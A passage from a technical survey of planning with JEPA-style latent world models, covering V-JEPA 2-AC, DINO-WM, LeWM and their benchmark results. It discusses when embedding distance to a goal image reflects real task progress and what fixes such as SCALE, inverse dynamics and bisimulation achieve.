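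The score covers only the end of the plan, so a plan that scrapes the gripper along the desk scores the same as one that lifts it clear if both end in the same view. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, note that the cost function can include penalties besides the distance to the goal embedding. An engineer could add a penalty for scraping, but only if they anticipated the problem.

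### V-JEPA 2-AC on two robot arms

Assran and colleagues used this loop on real robots. They froze the V-JEPA 2 video encoder, trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters, and called the combination V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". The training data was just under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm remotely. The recordings included failed attempts, and training used no task or success labels.

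The encoder turns each frame into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell, about 360,000 in all. An action is seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position (three), orientation (three) and opening (one). The predictor learned to output the next frame's grid from the earlier grids, the actions and the gripper's measured state. Training also used a second loss, computed after feeding the predictor's own output back in for one more step, so that the predictor learned to work from slightly wrong inputs.

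To plan $T$ steps ahead from the current grid $z_k$, the planner minimises what Assran and colleagues call an energy:

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $P$ is the predictor, $s_k$ is the gripper's current state and $z_g$ is the grid of the goal image. Proprioception enters only through $s_k$, as an input to the prediction. The comparison itself is between two image grids, so the user has to supply a photograph but no target readings for the arm. The arm's final pose still affects the energy as far as the camera can see it.

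Assran and colleagues tested the planner on two Franka arms, each with one low-resolution camera, in two labs that don't appear in the Droid data. They collected no new data on these robots and used the same network weights in both labs. They compared the planner with Octo, an open-source policy that takes a goal image as input. Each lab ran 10 trials per task, so each figure below is an average over 20 trials.

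| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 15% | 75% |
| Carry a box to a position | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The planner did much better on most tasks that involved an object, but the two were equal on reaching and nearly equal on carrying the box. The planner grasped the box in only 25% of trials when grasping was the whole task, but succeeded in 65% when it had to pick the box up and place it. Placing the box requires grasping it first, so the two sets of trials must have differed in something else, perhaps the starting position or what counted as a grasp. It is therefore risky to draw strong conclusions from any single row.

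The pick-and-place results also depended on intermediate goal images. The planner received three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. It planned towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4, switching at these fixed times whether or not the arm had reached the earlier goal.

The planner needs these intermediate images because it looks only a short way ahead. In the settings Assran and colleagues report for the second lab, it considered one action at a time, with a maximum movement of about 13 centimetres. Each movement therefore has to bring the view closer to the goal image. If the only goal image shows a cup on the far side of the table with the gripper beside it, moving the empty gripper across may improve the match more than going back for the cup. Looking further ahead would help in principle, but prediction errors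 build up with each step, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. Assran and colleagues say that pick-and-place without intermediate images still needs longer planning. In their tests, a person had already divided the task into stages, and the latent distance only had to guide the arm through each one.

They also ran the loop with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator, which they trained further on Droid. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action with 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800 on the same graphics card. At those speeds, the 18 steps of a pick-and-place attempt take 72 minutes with Cosmos and about 5 with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place. Using fewer samples may partly explain these results, but matching V-JEPA 2-AC's 800 would have taken Cosmos about 40 minutes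 per action.

In a plot of the energy for one reaching task, the correct movement was 10 centimetres along one axis, but the energy was lowest at about 5, so the arm would move in the right direction and stop halfway. Replanning can make up for this. If every movement covered half of the remaining distance, the arm would be within a centimetre of the target after four movements. In the three reaching tests that Assran and colleagues plotted, the gripper got closer with every step and ended less than 4 centimetres from its goal. An error of that size matters little for reaching, but can easily make the gripper miss the rim of a cup.

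Assran and colleagues chose the camera's position by hand, trying several before settling on one that worked in all their experiments. The position matters because the predictor has to infer from the image which way "forward" points for the robot, and often can't when the robot's base is out of view. Searching for a camera position was a form of tuning on the test setup, even though the planner needed no new robot data.

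### A frozen encoder or one trained with the predictor

DINO-WM also uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, which learned from photographs and never from robot data. The score is the squared distance between the predicted and goal grids. Zhou and colleagues train only a small predictor, with about 19 million parameters, on recordings from the environment where the agent will act, so a new environment needs new recordings but no new encoder. On Push-T, success rose from 8% with 200 recordings to 48% with 1,000 and 92% with 18,500.

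Zhou and colleagues also swapped the encoder and tested each version on 50 pairs of start and goal frames per task. DINOv2 can output a grid of patch embeddings or one vector for the whole image. In "Reach", both joints of a simulated arm have to match the goal.

| Encoder | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, grid of patches | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINOv2, single vector | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
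| R3M, single vector | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet trained on photographs, single vector | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

Zhou and colleagues think that a single vector loses details about where things are. The grid could help by making the future easier to predict or by making the distance to the goal more accurate. This comparison can't separate these effects, because the planner uses the same embedding for prediction and for measuring distance.

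Using a larger encoder doesn't necessarily improve planning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, reran DINO-WM with four sizes of DINOv2. It solved 88% to 90% of the Push-T tasks with all four. In the maze, it solved every task with the smallest and 72% to 74% with the three larger ones. It did worse on Push-T with other encoders: 72% with MAE (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images), 68% with SigLIP, and 26% with ResNet.

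In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) instead train the encoder and predictor together on the environment's own images. Their model, LeWM, has 15 million parameters and represents each frame as a single vector of 192 numbers. The main loss is the squared error of the predicted next embedding, $\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$.

As with V-JEPA 2's loss, the encoder could get a perfect score by giving every frame the same embedding. Researchers call this *collapse*, and it would make planning impossible, since every plan would end at distance zero from the goal. DINO-WM avoids it because training can't change a frozen encoder. LeWM avoids it with a second loss, SIGReg, which penalises embeddings that don't spread out like a bell curve in every direction. Testing that shape directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions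 and compares each one-dimensional set of values with a standard bell curve. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \text{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $Z$ is a batch of embeddings and $\lambda$ is 0.1. PLDM, an earlier model that also trained both parts together, needed seven loss terms, and its success rate on Push-T was 18% lower.

LeWM plans the same way as DINO-WM but up to 48 times faster, because its predictor handles one vector per frame instead of a whole grid. A full plan takes less than a second. LeWM did better than DINO-WM on Push-T and Reach and slightly worse on moving a cube with a simulated arm. One vector can therefore be enough, despite the low scores for single vectors in the table above. An encoder trained on the task's own images can fit what matters for Push-T into 192 numbers, which a general-purpose encoder apparently does not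 do.

Compared with other methods, LeWM did worst on the simplest task, moving a dot between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that a scene with so little variation can't fill 192 dimensions evenly, so SIGReg forces the embeddings into an unnatural shape. SIGReg prevents collapse, but *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that an encoder trained with it can still leave out physical quantities that a planner needs.

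### What the planner assumes about the distance

All three systems choose the plan whose predicted ending is nearest the goal in embedding space. This is a good choice if latent distance stays roughly in proportion to distance in the task. One way to make this exact is to require two positive constants, $a$ and $b$, such that for every situation $s$ the agent might reach,

$$a\,D(s, g) \;\le\; \lVert E(s) - E(g) \rVert \;\le\; b\,D(s, g),$$

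where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ is the task distance to the goal situation $g$, for instance the centimetres between the drawer's position and its target. This is a *bounded-distortion* condition. If it holds and the world model predicts perfectly, the chosen plan ends at most $b/a$ times as far from the goal as the best plan available.

For example, suppose each centimetre of drawer error adds between 0.01 and 0.03 to the latent distance, and the best plan in the sample would leave the drawer 2 centimetres off. That plan's latent distance is at most 0.06. The planner picks the plan with the lowest latent distance, so its choice is also at most 0.06, but the drawer could be up to 6 centimetres off. If each predicted embedding can also be off by 0.01, the limit rises to 8 centimetres.

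The lower bound fails when frames look alike but differ in ways that matter to the task, and the upper bound fails when equally good frames look different. The invented desk frames from earlier show both failures. The drawer 8 centimetres off had a latent distance of 0.06, or 0.0075 per centimetre. With the lamp on, a drawer 0.1 centimetres off had a latent distance of 0.31, or 3.1 per centimetre. The second rate is over 400 times the first, so the guarantee is useless for that desk.

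A planner may still do well there. If the lamp is on throughout, it adds a similar amount to every plan's distance, so the best plan can still come first. The condition guarantees a good choice, but a planner can succeed without it as long as it ranks a good plan first.

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, prove a guarantee closer to this need. They take one start, one goal and $M$ candidate plans, and compare the true outcomes' squared latent distances to the goal with their squared task distances. Let $\rho$ be the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists, which doesn't change when every latent distance shifts by the same amount. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the squared task distances. With perfect predictions, the chosen plan's squared task distance exceeds the best one's by at most

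$$2\sigma\sqrt{M(1 - \rho)}.$$

A further term covers prediction errors and disappears when there are none.

This bound is very loose for realistic searches. With 800 candidates and a correlation of 0.95, it allows the chosen plan to be 12.6 standard deviations worse than the best. The highest and lowest of 800 values in a bell-shaped set are usually only six or seven standard deviations apart, so the bound would rule out nothing. To guarantee a result within one standard deviation of the best, the correlation would have to be about 0.9997. Hu and colleagues found much weaker agreement in the encoders they tested. Planners can work in practice, but this bound does little to guarantee it, so only experiments can show whether a given encoder is good enough.

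In both conditions, someone also has to choose how to measure task distance. Measuring it in centimetres would bring back the problem that a target just behind a closed drawer front is close by but many steps away.

### Adding the robot's own measurements

One camera often can't show how far away the gripper is or exactly how wide it is open. The robot measures both, so a planner can add them to the cost:

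$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_T - z_g \rVert^2 + w\,\lVert \hat{p}_T - p_g \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{p}_T$ is the predicted body state at the end of the plan, $p_g$ is the target reading and $w$ is a weight, such as the 0.1 used by the planners in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*. Predicting the gripper's position is easy when actions are changes in that position, as in V-JEPA 2-AC: the planner could add the planned changes to the current reading.

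The weight is harder to get right because the first term has no physical units. Suppose opening the drawer from 12 to 20 centimetres lowers the image term by 0.02, but leaves the gripper 10 centimetres from its recorded position, a squared error of 0.01 square metres. With a weight of 0.1, the body term adds only 0.001 and hardly affects the choice. With a weight of 10, it adds 0.1, so the planner puts the gripper in its recorded position instead of finishing opening the drawer. The body term contains no information about the drawer or the mug, so weighting it too heavily leaves the arm in the right pose but the task unfinished.

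Body readings can also help a world model without a separate term. Zhou and colleagues attach them to the image embeddings when available, so the predictor can use them. But they aren't always necessary. On Push-T, LeWM did better with images alone than DINO-WM did with both images and body readings, perhaps because the camera already shows the agent's position clearly.

### Policies that take the goal as an input

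A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal frame as input, usually as an embedding, but doesn't compute a distance to it. For their comparison, Assran and colleagues trained Octo to imitate the recorded actions in Droid. For each moment in a recording, they used a frame from up to 20 steps later as the goal image, which is hindsight relabelling applied to imitation.

The bounded-distortion condition doesn't apply to such a policy. Like a linear probe, the network can give large weights to embedding components that barely affect the latent distance, so the embedding only has to contain the information the policy needs. A policy is also fast because it needs only one pass through the network per action, while V-JEPA 2-AC scored 8,000 candidates for each action.

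The drawback is that the policy has to learn in advance what to do for each kind of goal. Fung and colleagues describe planning as needing more computation than calling a policy, but more likely to work in situations outside the training data. The robot results fit this view, since the planner did better in two labs that weren't in the training data. But they don't isolate the effect of planning, because Octo and V-JEPA 2-AC also had different encoders, network designs and training data. Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings before it saw Droid, far more than V-JEPA 2-AC.

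*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, using a goal-conditioned network to propose plans and a frozen world model to choose between them. The work was motivated by a problem with search and tested on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze to the place shown in an image. The existing planner, H-JEPA, has three levels. The upper levels choose intermediate goals as embeddings, so nobody has to supply pictures of them. Each level improves its plans by gradient descent, making small changes that lower the predicted distance to the goal.

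Liu and colleagues stopped this search at different points, executed the plans from the same saved simulator states, and measured the squared latent distance between the robot's actual final view and the intermediate goal. The average distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 rounds of changes but had risen to 23.4 after 90 rounds, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The later changes mostly found actions for which the world model's predictions were too optimistic.

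They then gave the world model eight plans at a time and checked how often it picked the one with the best real outcome. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The model was right 12.0% of the time with plans from the long gradient search, and 22.0% of the time with plans from the goal-conditioned network, which had learned from recorded movements. It therefore did better than chance when the plans resembled its training data, but not when a search had tuned them to score well.

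Choosing the best of 100 proposals, without gradient search, reduced the real distance to 20.2. All these distances are measured in latent space, so on their own they don't prove that the robot got closer to its goal in the maze. Liu and colleagues also report that the combined method reached more goals with less computation in both navigation and manipulation tasks.

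## When the distance measures the wrong parts of the scene

An agent steered by latent distance responds to the drawer only if moving the drawer changes that distance. This can go wrong in three ways. The embedding may contain no information about how far the drawer is open. It may contain that information in numbers that vary too little to affect the distance much. Or the drawer may have a reasonable effect on the distance, while the lamp, the background or the arm's own pose has a much larger one. In all three cases, the arm could stop with the drawer half shut and a small latent distance to the goal frame. But the remedies differ, and a linear probe helps only with detecting missing information.

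### How much each part of an embedding counts

Hu and colleagues give a simple way to work out how much each part of an embedding contributes to the squared Euclidean distance. They describe the embeddings by their *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the embeddings vary along them. The squared distance between two frames is then the sum of the squared differences along these directions. Take one direction, and let $c$ and $c'$ be the coordinates of two frames picked independently. If the coordinates average zero and have variance $\lambda$, the expected contribution is

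$$\mathbb{E}[(c - c')^2] = \mathbb{E}[c^2] + \mathbb{E}[c'^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[c'] = 2\lambda.$$

This quantity is the direction's *metric leverage*.

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per frame. One follows the mug's position and has variance 0.01, and the other follows the arm's appearance and has variance 4. Their expected contributions to the squared distance between two independently drawn frames are 0.02 and 8, so the mug accounts for about 0.25% of the total. A linear probe can still recover the mug's position with an $R^2$ of 1, because it can multiply the first number by a large constant. The latent distance doesn't rescale the numbers, so moving the mug by two standard deviations changes the distance only as much as changing the arm's appearance by a tenth of a standard deviation.

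If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared mug distance is 0.0025. Hu and colleagues prove that this correlation can be arbitrarily close to zero even when a linear probe recovers the variable perfectly.

A high probe score is therefore weak evidence of how a planner that uses the plain distance will behave, although a goal-conditioned policy could still use the information. A probe that gets only the first few principal components is more useful, because those components contribute most to the distance. Hu and colleagues also ran this version.

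Low leverage doesn't prove that a planner will fail either. Leverage is an average over random pairs of frames, but a planner compares outcomes that all start from the same frame, and the arm may look nearly the same in all of them.

### Training the distance to follow the state

Hu and colleagues measured how well latent distance follows task state in five simulated tasks. For each task, they chose a short list of engineered state features. In Push-T, these were the agent's two coordinates, the block's two coordinates, and the sine and cosine of the block's angle. They calculated the rank correlation between latent distance and distance in these features over 1.12 million pairs of frames held out of training.

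| Task | LeWM | DINO-WM | LeWM with a state decoder | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The first two columns compare the two planners from the previous section. On Push-T, linear probes recovered the six features with an average $R^2$ of 0.92 from LeWM and 0.87 from DINO-WM. So LeWM's embeddings contained slightly more information about the task, but the distances between them followed the task far less closely.

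SIGReg, the loss that keeps LeWM from collapsing, may be part of the reason, because it pushes the embeddings toward equal variance in every direction. If the variances were exactly equal, and the six Push-T features took up six of the 192 directions, the features would account for about 3% of the expected squared distance, and the correlation would be about 0.18. This isn't a full explanation, because the same calculation gives 0.10 for Two-Room, where the measured value was 0.41.

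SCALE, the method in the last column, adds a term to LeWM's loss. In each training step it samples 4,096 pairs of frames, half from within the same short clip and half from different recordings. For pair $k$, let $x_k$ be the squared latent distance and $y_k$ the squared distance in the chosen features. After rescaling both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde{x}_k\,\tilde{y}_k,$$

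which is one minus the ordinary correlation. It falls when frames with very different task states end up further apart than frames with similar ones. The planner stays the same and still uses only images.

The column next to it is a control, in which Hu and colleagues gave LeWM the same state labels but used them to train a small extra network that predicts the state from the embedding. This makes the state easier to decode without constraining the distances. It raised the average $R^2$ on Push-T to 0.98, above SCALE's 0.95, but barely changed the rank correlations.

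The planning results below use iCEM, an improved version of the cross-entropy method. Each result is an average over two training runs and five search budgets, ranging from 30 to 9,000 simulated plans per decision.

| Task | LeWM | DINO-WM | LeWM with a state decoder | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9% | 51.7% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 78.8% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 64.3% | 62.5% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
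| Two-Room | 82.5% | 98.2% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 80.9% | 90.4% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

SCALE did better than LeWM on every task, including with the ordinary cross-entropy method, where the gains ranged from 0.3 to 11.7 percentage points. The control gained less on three tasks and did worse on PointMaze. The clearest case is Two-Room, where SCALE and the control had the same labels and nearly perfect probe scores, but only SCALE improved the distance and substantially improved planning.

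Push-T doesn't fit this account so well. The control did slightly better than SCALE on it, although the control's rank correlation was 0.18 and SCALE's was 0.77. Hu and colleagues point out that the control recovered the block's pose more precisely and made slightly more accurate predictions. DINO-WM is a stronger counterexample, because its distances followed the Push-T state well but its planner came last. Its prediction error, relative to the spread of its embeddings, was eight times LeWM's. Better distances seem to help when the rest of the system stays the same, but rank correlation is a poor guide for choosing between systems.

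Putting too much weight on the alignment term can lower success. In a single training run on PointMaze, success averaged 80.2% without the term, 91.7% with a weight of 0.03, 83.4% with the weight of 0.1 that Hu and colleagues used everywhere, and 75.2% with a weight of 1. The decline could be due to the maze's walls, which straight-line distance between positions doesn't reflect, although Two-Room also has a wall and success there kept rising with the weight.

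SCALE also reintroduces engineered state features during training. Someone has to choose the features and their relative scales. For the cube task, Hu and colleagues doubled the gripper's rotation angle before taking its sine and cosine, because a two-fingered gripper looks the same after half a turn. Goal frames were supposed to make such details unnecessary. The simulator supplied all the feature values, but on a real desk someone would have to measure the drawer and the mug throughout the training recordings, though not afterwards.

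### Variables the encoder leaves out

The same probes failed to recover one feature in the cube task, the sine of the gripper's doubled angle. LeWM's $R^2$ for it was −0.26, which is worse than always guessing the average, and a small neural network did little better, at −0.04. If the embedding lacks this information, changing the weights in the distance can't help, and the encoder has to learn to capture it.

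*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* describes a more damaging example, which it calls *physical representation laziness*. A white ball bounces around a small arena by itself, and the agent has to push a red ball to a target without hitting the white one. LeWM's embeddings of this scene varied from frame to frame, as SIGReg requires, so they hadn't collapsed, but the variation followed the white ball instead of the red one. The rank correlation between latent distance and difference in position was 0.42 for the white ball and −0.01 for the red one. The agent could control only the red ball, and its plans succeeded 1.1% of the time.

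The remedy was another decoder used only in training. It had to predict where the balls were and how large they looked, from boxes $b_i = (x, y, \text{width}, \text{height})$ that the simulator drew around them. Several white balls look identical, so a list of their positions has no natural order. The decoder therefore predicted a sum over the balls,

$$y = \sum_i \left[\cos(W^\top b_i),\; \sin(W^\top b_i)\right],$$

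where $W$ is a fixed set of frequencies. Swapping two balls leaves this sum unchanged. With the decoder, success rose to 92.4% for plans of four steps and 62.1% for plans of eight. With six white balls, it reached 67.2% and 13.0%.

The effect of training a decoder suggests that the red ball's position was missing from the embedding. A distance correlation near zero can't show this by itself, because the position could have been present but had very little effect on the distance. In Hu and colleagues' control, the state was already decodable in most tasks, and training a decoder hardly changed the distances. In this paper, training a decoder raised the red ball's correlation to 0.43. On Push-T, where LeWM already contains the state, the decoder had little effect, as in the control, and the correlation rose only from 0.138 to 0.144.

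Scenes with small objects provide firmer evidence. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a flat simulated arena where a small disc has to push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. In the easiest version, the disc only has to reach the zone. In their tests, LeWM solved 98% of Push-T trials but only 3 of 1,200 trials in this arena. A hand-written controller with access to privileged state solved 82%, so most of the trials were solvable.

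Strohm and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the disc's position from LeWM's embeddings. Its average error was 163 pixels in a frame 512 pixels wide, barely better than the error of about 165 pixels from always guessing the disc's average position. The objects' positions were no easier to recover. Across 1,000 random action sequences, the standard deviation of the planner's scores was a thousandth of their average, so the planner had almost no basis for choosing one sequence over another.

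They attribute this to how little of the picture changes in response to the agent. Under the same random actions, 0.37% of the frame changed at each prediction step, compared with 0.64% in Push-T. If the encoder leaves out the disc and the objects, consecutive frames have almost the same embedding, and the predictor can copy the current one forward with little error. SIGReg still requires embeddings to vary, but differences between scenes, such as the colours and positions of the zones, can presumably provide that variation.

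To test this explanation, Strohm and colleagues changed the scene and trained LeWM again. Doubling the objects' radius made them easier to see, but the disc still rarely moved them. The share of the frame that changed stayed at 0.36%, and LeWM solved none of 400 trials. Lighter objects and a larger, faster disc raised that share to 1.10% in one version and 1.65% in another, and success rose to 10% and 53%. The objects' movement therefore mattered more than their size. No single threshold applies to every task, though, because LeWM did well on Push-T, where the share was close to that of the failing scenes.

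The same problem could easily occur on a real desk. A mug takes up a small part of a wide camera view, and in most recordings the arm doesn't touch it.

### Recovering the action from two frames

Strohm and colleagues fixed the encoder without any state labels, through *inverse dynamics*. A small network $h$ gets the embeddings of two consecutive frames and has to work out which action the agent took between them:

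$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2.$$

An encoder that leaves out the disc can't do well on this, because nothing else in the picture shows which way the disc went. The same network was also applied to predicted embeddings and was discarded after training. The disc's position could then be decoded to within 8.5 pixels, and average success rose from 0.3% to 34.8%.

Two controls support their explanation. When they shuffled the actions among the training examples, so that the network was the same but the answers were wrong, success stayed at 0.2%. When they applied the loss only to the predictions, where it couldn't change the encoder, success was 1%.

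The average combines levels with very different success rates. The repaired model reached 99% on the version where the disc only has to move to a zone. On the two middle levels, where the disc has to push an object, success was 24% and 16%, and on the hardest it was zero. The 24% is weak evidence of deliberate pushing, because always moving in one well-chosen direction, regardless of the goal, solves 20% of those trials. The same strategy solves none of the trials at the next level, so the 16% is better evidence.

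General-purpose features didn't solve the problem here. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder and a small trained layer that reduced its output to 192 numbers, the success rate was 4.8%, or 16.3% with inverse dynamics added. DINOv2 might still work for such scenes with the whole grid of patches, since DINO-WM does much better on other tasks with the grid than with a single vector.

Inverse dynamics can miss objects that the agent doesn't touch. If the arm moves without touching the mug, the arm's position in the two frames is enough to identify the action, so encoding the mug does not lower the loss. Strohm and colleagues found that the objects did become decodable in their experiment, but they present this as an observation, not as something the loss guarantees.

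*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines inverse dynamics with state labels, which it uses only in training. A second loss trains a network to predict the physical state from two consecutive embeddings, because the state includes speeds, which a single frame doesn't show. Adding this loss to inverse dynamics raised success from 63% to 85% on Reacher, from 83% to 98% on Push-T, from 94% to 100% on Two-Room and from 85% to 87% on the cube.

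Liu and colleagues' "state alignment" adds a decoder, as Hu and colleagues' control does, and doesn't directly align any distances. The large gain on Reacher suggests that inverse dynamics had left out something useful there, though Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the information was missing or just had little effect on the distance. LeWM's published score on Reacher is 86%, so the labels mostly closed a gap with LeWM, which doesn't use them.

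Strohm and colleagues also offer a check that takes little compute and can be run before any planning. They give the predictor one starting embedding and 32 random actions, then divide the variance of the predicted embeddings by their average squared distance from the start. The ratio was 0.0004 for the failed model and about 0.6 for the repaired one. Of the 28 models they trained, every one that scored below about 0.05 failed to plan. Above that level, success rates ranged from 1% to 83%, so the check can rule out a model but can't show that it will work.

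### Colours, backgrounds and distractors

Even if the embedding responds properly to the drawer, something irrelevant can change the distance more than the drawer does. A background that stays the same does little harm, since it adds roughly the same numbers to both embeddings, and these cancel in the distance. Problems arise when the background differs between the goal frame and the current frame, or when both frames differ from those used in training.

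Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used *stable-worldmodel*, a shared set of tools for testing world models, to recolour parts of the Push-T scene after training. The new colours do not affect how the block moves.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

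The scores in the top row are far below the 94% and 92% that LeWM and DINO-WM reach in the same study's standard test, so these figures are only useful for comparison with each other. DINO-WM's score fell less than the others, perhaps because DINOv2's training photographs contained so many colours, but it also started lower. Maes and colleagues also covered parts of the scene with coloured squares. All the models still worked with a few squares, then got worse quickly as the number grew.

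*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) tested DINO-WM in a maze where it normally succeeded in 80% of trials. A slight change of background cut this to 72%, and a strong colour gradient cut it to 48%. With coloured dots moving about the maze, it still succeeded in 78% of trials. On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, moving dots cut success from 48% to 12%. The harm from a distractor evidently depends a lot on the task and the amount of training data. Each condition had only 50 trials, so small differences mean little.

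Toso and colleagues also examined which parts of the maze image dominated the features of DINOv2 and two similar encoders. In all three, the first principal component mostly captured the background and layout rather than the ball that the agent controls.

These tests don't prove that the distance caused the failures. A new background also gives the predictor embeddings it never saw in training, and bad predictions would ruin a plan even if the distance were perfect. Maes and colleagues found that prediction error hardly differed between LeWM's successful and failed plans, which makes bad predictions a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

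An attack on the goal image separates the two more cleanly because it leaves the current frame and the predictor unchanged. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) changed each colour value in the goal image by at most 4 steps out of 255, too little for people to see, and LeWM's planner moved the block to a false target. Random noise of twice that size was harmless. Ordinary camera noise is therefore unlikely to cause this failure, but two pictures that look identical can still have quite different embeddings.

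None of these tests moved the camera. Shifting the tripod slightly would be a natural next test, because it would change nearly every pixel while leaving the desk untouched. The closest evidence comes from the reward encoders trained on Meta-World, some of which tracked progress from only certain camera positions.

### Making the encoder less sensitive

The simplest response is to vary the irrelevant parts of the scene during training. Toso and colleagues altered the backgrounds in 40% of the maze recordings, and DINO-WM's average drop in success under the test changes shrank from 21.5% to 7.8%. This works best for changes that someone anticipated. Under the strong gradient, which was unlike anything in the altered recordings, success still fell by 22%.

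Their own method adds a small encoder on top of the frozen one and trains it so that frames are close when they lead to similar futures. For two frames with new embeddings $w$ and $w'$, actions $a$ and $a'$, and a predictor $T$, the loss is

$$\left(\lVert w - w' \rVert - \gamma\,\lVert T(w, a) - T(w', a') \rVert\right)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. This is a form of *bisimulation*, a theory that treats two situations as equivalent if they behave the same way from then on. A checked floor and a plain floor make no difference to how the ball rolls, so in principle they should get the same embedding.

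The loss alone can't make that distinction. If two frames differ in something that persists, their distance $d$ is about the same one step later, and the only way to make $d$ equal to $\gamma d$ is to shrink $d$ to zero. This applies equally to a floor colour and to a drawer that stays open. Toso and colleagues prevent a general collapse with another term that maintains variance in every direction except the leading ones, where they expect to find background. So the method depends partly on a guess about where the irrelevant information is. If the drawer affected one of those leading directions, training could remove it too.

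The guess was good in these tests. In the maze, the method had a 78% success rate in the unchanged scene and lost at most 2.6% of its success under any change. On Push-T, it lost 7.8% on average, compared with 47.6% for DINO-WM. But its success rate in the unchanged Push-T scene was 36%, compared with DINO-WM's 48%, so its advantage appears only when the scene changes.

A more direct solution is to remove the background before encoding, for example with object masks, but this reintroduces an engineered feature.

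### Learning from people's comparisons

People can usually tell which of two attempts is closer to what they wanted, even if they can't list the features that matter. RAPL, the method introduced in *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023), uses such judgements to train an encoder. A person compares videos of robot behaviour, and training adjusts the encoder so that its distances agree with the person's choices. The agent's reward then comes from optimal transport between its own video and a preferred one.

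If the person comparing the videos cares about the drawer and not the lamp, their answers should gradually raise the drawer's influence on the distance and lower the lamp's. Nobody has to measure the drawer or even mention it. But the videos have to differ in the features that might matter. If the lamp is on in every video, the answers contain no information about whether the person cares about it.

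On tasks where the person cared only about progress, the setting that suits XIRL best, RAPL with 150 comparisons reached about the same final success as the alignment method behind XIRL with 500 demonstrations. Tian and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which optimal transport on an encoder without this adjustment had a success rate near zero in manipulation tasks. Optimal transport is evidently not enough if the distances between single frames are wrong.

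A follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), reports that in a toy environment RAPL matched the true reward on one task and outperformed other visual rewards on another. In the same environment, a network trained to predict the person's preferences was competitive with RAPL without using a goal frame. When preference comparisons are available, a reward based on the distance between frames therefore isn't always worth using.

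## When the goal looks near but is many steps away

Even if the encoder captures the gripper and the drawer accurately, and the latent distance gives each a sensible weight, the agent can be many steps from a goal frame that looks almost the same as its current view. For example, when the gripper is just outside the closed drawer and its target is just inside, the latent distance may be small while the reachability distance is large.

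Besides obstacles, the gap can come from steps that the agent can't undo. Pushing the mug off the desk might take one step, but an arm that can't reach the floor can never put it back. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, write the reachability distance from $s$ to $g$ as $d^*(s, g)$ and set it to infinity if no sequence of actions leads from $s$ to $g$. For the mug, it is 1 on the way down and infinite on the way back. The Euclidean distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions, so no encoder can make it match $d^*$ here. A *quasimetric* is a distance that may depend on direction, but is never longer than a route through a third point.

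### Why a short-sighted planner rejects the detour

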